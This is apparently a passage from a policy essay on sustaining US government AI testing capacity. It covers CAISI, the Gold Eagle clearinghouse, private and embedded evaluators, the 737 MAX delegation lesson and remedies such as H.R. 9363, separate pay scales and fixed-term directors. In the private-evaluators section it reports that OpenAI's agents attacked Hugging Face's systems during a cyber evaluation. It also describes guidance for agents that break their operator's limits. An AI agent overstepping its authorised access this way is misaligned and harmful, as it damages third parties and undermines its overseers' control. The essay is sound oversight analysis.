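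The Brennan Center also writes that the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI, and that political dismissals removed the NSA's leaders in 2025. So moving the work to security agencies does not protect it from political turnover. It does not solve the hiring problem either, because these agencies need many of the same engineers as CAISI and also pay far less than the laboratories. The order told OPM to expand the recruitment of cyber specialists through the US Tech Force but provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for benchmarking, or which organisations should do the technical work.

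### Gold Eagle and the return of the testing center

The order's first visible result was Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 as a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them and helps decide which flaws software makers should fix first. Anyone can report a flaw on a website that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

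The White House credits the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department with setting up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It does not mention CAISI, and the order gave the Commerce Department no part in the clearinghouse, although Commerce's own agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. The omission took no testing away from CAISI because, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains, the clearinghouse is separate from the framework for evaluating models. But the flaws a model finds in real software are good evidence of its ability, and CAISI has to ask for that evidence because it is outside the clearinghouse.

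By autumn the agencies were working together more closely. On 16 October the center, by then called CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices cover cases in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes agents that an attacker has tricked into misbehaving.

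The document draws on the center's experience running secure tests of advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It asks developers to report incidents and near misses to both CAISSI and the NSA. The security agencies evidently still wanted the civilian testers' knowledge four months after the order reduced NIST to a consultative role.

### What secret testing leaves out

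There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, such as protecting the test tasks and any intelligence behind them, but secrecy also makes errors harder to find. CAISI noticed its unusual settings for SWE-bench Verified only by reading other evaluators' published transcripts. Nobody outside government could catch a similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark.

The administration has also kept the rules for testing secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. He also asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments,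 which would directly affect the British institute.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, so it was unclear whether pre-release testing under the framework had begun.

The order is also narrow in scope, covering hacking ability but not biological weapons, which CAISI had assessed too. The White House has told developers that the programme excludes open-weight models. It told them this on the day that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was promoting worldwide adoption of American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Yet testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

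Security agencies can publish a conclusion without releasing all the evidence behind it. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office announced that American developers had reported AI discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use today. They judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. That reassurance is useful, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the statement did not identify the affected systems, so a bank could not tell whether it used one of them.

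A civilian center can also use classified expertise without handing all its work to security agencies. CAISI's agreements with developers already allowed classified testing and let specialists from other agencies take part, ExecutiveGov reported in May. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This arrangement gives intelligence agencies access to the model and still lets a civilian institute publish what it safely can.

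### Private evaluators

METR, a California non-profit founded by former OpenAI employee Beth Barnes, is known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete. Companies give METR early access to models, but they set the terms. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and its report disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had a reason to check for leaks, because it had shared sensitive information about how it built the model, but readers had to trust that it had not used its veto for anything else.

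METR relies on donations. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free computing and access to models. It therefore depends less on the companies than a contractor would, but it still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a developer unhappy with a report can choose another evaluator next time.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial evaluator specialising in security. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had cited its work in their security evaluations. A company with that much money can offer high salaries and stock, and so compete for engineers who would never consider a federal job. But its business depends on keeping a few large AI developers as customers. Its engineers may be honest, but an outsider can't easily tell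 whether they softened a conclusion to keep a contract.

Private evaluators can sometimes investigate what government testers do not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published the next month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR probably could not have established this without OpenAI's records. The attack happened while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents, so pre-deployment testing as governments usually practise it, such as a 30-day inspection before release, can come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

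### Evaluators inside the companies, and audits

An embedded evaluator works inside a company over a long period, instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks. ANI reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company on 12 September 2026 to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch a model during training and see how the company uses it internally, which would help them catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

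The pledges do not make the evaluators independent. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An embedded evaluator also depends on the company for information every day, and may come to share its staff's outlook. A contract could reduce these risks by fixing the length of the arrangement, protecting the right to publish and giving the evaluator someone in government to call.

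On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which companies can't abandon as easily as a pledge like the accord. But the audits' usefulness depends on the auditor's access and independence. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as commercial evaluators.

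Audits also have a different purpose from evaluations. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, such as running every test it promised and reporting the scores correctly. A company can pass such an audit even if weak elicitation led its tests to understate what the model can do. To notice this, the auditor needs staff who could have run the tests better.

Under the established system for financial auditing, American companies listed on the stock market must hire and pay outside auditors. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up a separate board to inspect the auditors' work. The board employs experienced accountants because its inspectors must be able to recognise a bad audit. Nobody yet does the same job for AI audits under the White House accord.

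### Testing by the companies themselves

The companies have the best access to their own models. Their engineers can test a model throughout its training, compare many versions, read internal records and train it further to bring out a dangerous ability. They don't have to negotiate for access or wait for a security clearance, and they can start changing the safeguards the same day they find a problem. Most testing will therefore probably remain inside the companies whatever governments do.

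Companies sometimes act on bad news even when it costs them money. Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos Preview and gave it first to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. Restricting access may have brought publicity, but it also limited what Anthropic could earn from the model, at least for a while.

Still, a developer that tests its own model is judging something it wants to sell. Many of the testers own shares in the company, and a delay may let a competitor release first. Even if nobody lies, managers under this pressure can allow three days for a test that needs ten, or accept the first reassuring result.

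Outsiders find vulnerabilities that companies miss. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several discovered by Britain's AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither report lists any found by CAISI. Transformer suggests that AISI has been better at this work, but CAISI's findings may also have been secret. Government tests can also expose inflated claims, as CAISI's did with claims about the coding ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

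### The lesson of the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has long let manufacturers do safety work on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it authorises employees of companies such as Boeing to do much of the checking in its name. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending this delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

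Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA engineers who might have demanded a safer design did not fully understand the change, partly because Boeing had not explained it to them properly.

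An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the delegation. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA could delegate tests and paperwork, but it still needed enough engineers of its own to notice that an important system had changed.

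The same problem would arise if a government relied on AI companies' tests. If a developer reports 100 tests and five are seriously flawed, officials who repeat ten at random have a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. Repeating 30 raises the chance to 84 per cent. Checking a sample therefore takes much less work than running every test, but the people who repeat a test must be at least as good at elicitation as those who ran it first, or they will reproduce the same falsely reassuring score.

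Delegating testing to companies is harder in AI than in aviation for several reasons. The FAA delegated a legal power it already had and could take back, whereas Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to license models. Aviation engineers also work to detailed standards built on decades of accident investigations, while AI testing has no settled standard for a company's employees to check a model against. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX after the second crash, but no government can recall an open-weight model.

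AI is easier to test than an airliner in another way. Several teams can test copies of the same model at once, whereas a government could not ask three teams to each build and fly a prototype airliner. Each team can also repeat the others' work at a modest cost, as the price of AISI's cyber tests shows. A government could therefore compare results from the company, METR and its own staff, and investigate where they differ.

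Experts inside government don't help if their superiors ignore them. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. CAISI may have had a similar experience in June 2026. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department apparently restricted Anthropic's models after another company warned that foreign adversaries might get around the models' safeguards. A government should check such a warning for itself. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision.

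## What would make government testing capacity last?

A government that leaves most testing to companies still needs its own skilled testers to check the results. No U.S. law guarantees that the government will keep them, because the Commerce Department created the testing center by its own decision and could close it. Most of the remedies that reformers propose already apply at other American agencies, and several of those agencies still lost staff or leaders in 2025. Their experience gives some evidence of how much each remedy can do.

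### A founding statute: H.R. 9363

A founding statute creates a public body and lists its duties, and only Congress can then abolish it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for one in January 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he thought it unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three other Republicans.

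The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members debated, would write the center into law as part of NIST and rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The director would evaluate American and foreign models and offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The White House would have to include the director in its interagency discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This access might have helped in June 2026, when the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

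The bill does much less to protect the people who do the work. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, and would need a developer's consent to publish information that came from it. The Secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. All of NIST now shares the same number of such positions.

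The whole section would also expire five years after enactment. This sunset clause would make Congress look at the center's record before renewing it, which addresses the objection that a permanent body can outlive its usefulness. But it makes recruitment harder as the expiry date approaches. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, an engineer offered a four-year post in 2029 could not count on finishing it. Congress could get much the same scrutiny without putting an end date on every job by requiring an outside review every few years, in which independent testers repeat a sample of the center's evaluations.

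The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) compares that sum with the $10 million appropriated for 2026. Transformer reports that the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That gives it about $15 million to spend this year, so $20 million would be an increase of about a third rather than a doubling.

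The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in the last week of June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Obernolte offered two amendments that were more important than these additions, then withdrew them. One would have raised the authorisation to $100 million, the figure in the draft he had released three weeks earlier with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The other would have let the center hire as many technical experts as its work required.

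Two explanations, which may both be true, have been given for the withdrawal of the $100 million. Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. The sum had support from both parties. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the Science Committee's chairman said that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July Obernolte still put the real need at close to $100 million a year.

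### The bill's chances after the elections

By 17 September the bill had not reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

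In 2024 a House committee and a Senate committee each approved a bill to authorise what was then the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop reported that the House version was much narrower. Neither bill became law, so even a unanimous committee vote is weak evidence that a bill will pass.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 senators and 31 representatives to override a veto. A simple founding statute may not face a veto, because Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in January that he supported one. But Kratsios wanted the center to concentrate on standards. A bill that also protected the director or required the center to publish would restrict the White House, which has reportedly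 stopped the center from publishing. Wiblin suggests putting the center's funding into a bill the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is an uncertain way to give the civilian AI centre a legal basis. The Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The AI provision described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* is a programme for reporting incidents inside the Defense Department. In November, Lau and colleagues found that lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the final text. The House intelligence committee has approved a bill to write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Congress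 may therefore give the NSA's centre a legal basis before the civilian one.

In February, senators from both parties introduced their own bill to write the federal AI standards center into law. The bill would also widen the power to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* also has a section on the center.

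Two other proposals would help indirectly, by creating work that the law requires the government to do. Managers at the relocated farm-economics agency protected the forecasts that the law required, and managers of a depleted testing unit would probably protect legally required tests too. The FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The SAFE AI Act would set federal safety requirements with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors had published only an outline by 19 November.

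A statute alone cannot protect staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by law in 2010, with its own pay scale and money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. The administration still tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees in April 2025. A judge stopped the layoffs within days, and the legal argument depended on whether the remaining staff could carry out the bureau's duties under the statute. A founding law therefore gives a court something to enforce if it lists duties the body must perform. H.R. 9363 requires evaluations, but it does not require publication or a minimum number of staff.

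### Money for several years

Multi-year funding lets managers sign longer contracts and plan tests that take more than a year to build. The cost to the Treasury would be small. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for that group of agencies, and $100 million for testing would be about an eighth of 1 per cent of that total. But with multi-year funding, Congress gives up a yearly chance to correct a badly run programme.

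A hostile administration can still hold up or take back such money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided several years of funding for semiconductor research, and the Biden administration committed $7.4 billion of it to Natcast, a new non-profit that was to run a national research centre. In August 2025, less than a year after that commitment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the money back and gave the work to NIST.

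Annual funding laws can also protect staff. The fiscal 2026 deal barred agencies from shifting funds to cut more than 5 per cent of the people supporting a programme without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Managers of a 50-person center would need approval to cut three or more people this way. But the rule does not apply to resignations, and Congress has to renew it every year.

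### Pay outside the general scale

Congress let the federal bank regulators set their own salaries in 1989, after many savings banks failed, and told them to keep pay comparable across their agencies. In 2002 it gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. GAO had found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Among its lawyers, accountants and examiners, annual turnover reached 15 per cent in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar federal jobs.

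How much the higher pay helped is unclear, because turnover in those jobs had already fallen to 9 per cent in 2001, before the new scale began. That fall probably happened because the end of the technology boom made private jobs scarcer. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left for private firms during banking booms, and their stays grew shorter over time, especially among the best educated. A special pay scale seems to reduce the pull of industry without removing it, and the AI boom is bigger than the banking boom was.

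If Congress raised the center's pay ceiling from $197,200 to $300,000, an engineer who chose the center over Anthropic's alignment post would give up $100,000 in salary over two years instead of $305,600, before counting stock. Paying 50 testers the new maximum would cost an extra $5.1 million a year. If they then stayed four years instead of two, their output under the earlier formula would rise from 70 to 83 per cent of the maximum, which is equivalent to adding almost seven fully trained people. The center could get the same gain by adding ten posts at the old salary for about $2 million, if it could fill them, so retention alone doesn't justify the higher pay. The better argument is that $300,000 may attract leading specialists who would refuse $197,200 and whom ten ordinary recruits can't replace.

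Higher pay doesn't protect staff from dismissal. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, has its own pay scale and is funded by banks, but it announced in April 2025 that it would cut about a fifth of its staff.

### Fees from the companies

Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, largely because the fees paid for more reviewers.

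The money came with deadlines. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, before Congress votes on them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the paper's data. If the finding is right, it should worry anyone planning to pay for AI tests this way, because developers would also want a promise of speed, and hurried tests tend to make models look safe.

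If the center charged the FDA's price for each model, it would have to test about 21 models a year to raise $100 million. A flat levy would be simpler. Split equally among the five developers known to have agreements with the center, the $100 million would come to $20 million each, about what Anthropic spends on personnel in a day.

Having so few payers increases the risk of capture. The Office of Thrift Supervision, another bank regulator, lived on fees from savings banks that could switch to a different regulator. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of its income. The office supervised Washington Mutual leniently until the bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. If five AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply 20 per cent. Congress could reduce the risk by fixing the levy in law and requiring companies to pay it to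 the Treasury whatever the tests found. The levy would also have to apply to every large developer, because companies could avoid one tied to a voluntary agreement by declining to sign.

### A director with a fixed term

A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can end it early. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after her agency reported weak employment figures. She was in the second year of a four-year term, and no law required him to show cause.

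The National Transportation Safety Board has more legal protection than the testing center. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. Like the testing center, it has no power to regulate, so its influence depends on whether people trust its findings. Its five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House nonetheless dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

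The courts have been narrowing protections against removal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the removal of members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Seila Law* (2020) it refused to extend that protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a year later it ruled the same way on a housing regulator. In May 2025 it allowed the president to keep two dismissed board members out of office while their lawsuits continued, and that December a federal appeals court upheld both dismissals. In a case argued the same month, the administration asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. A law drafted now should not depend on that precedent.

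The center's director might still qualify for protection from removal as an inferior officer. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, from inferior officers, whom a department head can appoint. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a for-cause limit on removal for an inferior officer, and *Seila Law* left that exception in place for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The director under H.R. 9363 could not make or enforce rules, which favors protection, but would run an office, which might count as administrative authority.

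In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Supreme Court decided that members of a health advisory panel were inferior officers, partly because the Health Secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations. A testing director whom the Secretary could neither remove freely nor overrule would look more like a principal officer, and would lose the exception for inferior officers. The safest design is therefore probably for Congress to let the Secretary set priorities and remove the director for stated reasons, including poor performance, and to require the Secretary to send those reasons to Congress. Even if a court struck down the limit on removal, the duty to explain could survive.

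This design also partly meets the objection that insulated officials aren't accountable to voters. An elected government would still decide which dangers the center studies and what to do about the results, and a five-year term would let most presidents appoint a director. But the president could no longer remove a director at once for reporting an unwelcome result, and some people regard even this limit as undemocratic.

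### A legal duty to publish

The law also requires the transportation board to publish a report on each accident it investigates, a duty the testing center lacks. Congress could replace "may" with "shall" in H.R. 9363 and set a deadline for publishing a summary of each completed evaluation. Details useful to an attacker could go into a classified annex for the responsible committees. To withhold the summary too, the Secretary would have to send those committees a signed written explanation. Writing and clearing these reports would take some staff time, but not much money.

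The larger drawback may be reduced access to models. Companies give the center unreleased models voluntarily, and some might stop if every bad result became public. Britain's institute relies on voluntary access and publishes regularly, so the two can coexist, at least while companies expect fair treatment. Delaying publication briefly so that a developer can fix a flaw first would remove the best reason for refusing access.

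A legal duty to publish a report doesn't guarantee that there will be people to write it. A 1990 law requires the government to produce an assessment of climate change at least every four years, but in April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer authors working on the next one. If the government misses the deadline, Congress and the courts have a definite failure to object to, but they can't do the scientific work themselves.

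### A research center run by a contractor

The government could move the testers outside the civil service. A federally funded research and development center works for one agency under a long-term agreement, and a university, non-profit or company runs it and employs its staff. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, is one. NIST has sponsored another, run by MITRE, for cybersecurity since 2014, so it already knows how to manage one.

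Contractors can pay much more than the civil service. In 2025, federal law capped the pay that the government would reimburse at about $670,000 per person, which is within the pay range for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Contractors' staff are not probationary federal employees, so an order to dismiss those employees doesn't apply to them. Federal rules also require these centers to avoid conflicts of interest and work objectively, which would be difficult for a commercial evaluator whose customers are AI companies.

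The government pays for this flexibility through the contractor's overheads, and it still needs its own experts to judge the work. It can also end the agreement, which runs for up to five years, and funding for particular projects can stop sooner. In April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for the public catalogue of software flaws it maintains would expire the next day. The government then extended the contract for 11 months. A contractor that depends on one customer also has reason to avoid offending it, so a director whom the White House disliked might not last much longer there than at NIST.

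### Experts on call

A reserve would consist of people who normally work elsewhere, hold a security clearance and train with the testing unit for a few weeks a year. The National Disaster Medical System works this way. Its doctors and nurses become temporary federal employees when the government calls them up. The Army Reserve tried a version for technology in June 2025, when it commissioned four executives, including people from Meta and OpenAI, as part-time officers. The difficulty, as those appointments show, is that the people who know most about frontier models often have a financial interest in them.

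A reserve of 60 experts serving 20 days each would cost about $756,000 a year at NIST's top daily rate for consultants, plus clearances and secure equipment. Academics and retired engineers would have fewer conflicts of interest than current laboratory staff, though their knowledge of the newest models would go out of date sooner. A reserve would be most useful for subjects that a small unit needs only occasionally, such as virology. It could not replace the permanent staff, because somebody has to keep the tests and computers ready for the reservists.

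### Which remedies would have worked?

The table shows what would probably have happened if each remedy had been in place during five events in or near the American center's recent history. These are judgements, and they assume that courts enforce the law.

| Remedy | Mass dismissal of new staff | Removal of a director | Stop on publication | Transfer of senior staff | Loss of staff to industry |
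|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute, as in H.R. 9363 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Multi-year money | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Separate pay scale | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fixed-term director, removable for cause | No | Uncertain | Partly | Partly | No |
| Duty to publish | No | No | Probably | No | Partly |
| Contractor-run research center | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
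| Industry fees | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Reserve of experts | No | No | No | No | No |

The founding statute, H.R. 9363, is a weak way to preserve testing capacity because it protects the center but not its staff. Nobody abolished the center between 2023 and 2026, so a law against abolishing it would have changed little in that period. It might still matter under a future president who wanted to close the center. Transformer expects a more secure center to attract more talent as well, but a five-year sunset makes the center less attractive to join.

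Collin Burns is the hardest case for the proposal for a fixed-term director. One account says he was still completing the formalities of joining in April 2026. If so, no protection had begun, and the Commerce Department could have withdrawn the offer. Transformer reports that he was four days into the job, in which case a for-cause rule would have covered him, and having once worked for Anthropic is hard to describe as neglect of duty. Such a rule would not have prevented Chris Fall's resignation.

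Protecting the director from dismissal without cause and requiring publication by law would guard against the stop on publication better together than separately. A director who published against instructions would otherwise be disobeying a lawful order, which may count as cause for dismissal. If the law required publication, the director could cite that requirement in defense. The administration could still have prevented publication by classifying the results.

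None of the remedies fully prevents the transfer of senior staff to the White House. Agencies routinely lend people to one another, and according to the Associated Press, the center's officials were asked only informally to report there. No statute can stop a senior official from making such a request to a director. A contractor's employees would be harder to transfer formally because they have a different employer, but their managers would still listen to an informal request.

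Higher pay, multi-year contracts and freedom to publish would each remove one reason to leave for industry. Fees would help only if they funded better salaries. A reserve is the only remedy here that would let a unit call on former testers, though it would prevent none of the five events.
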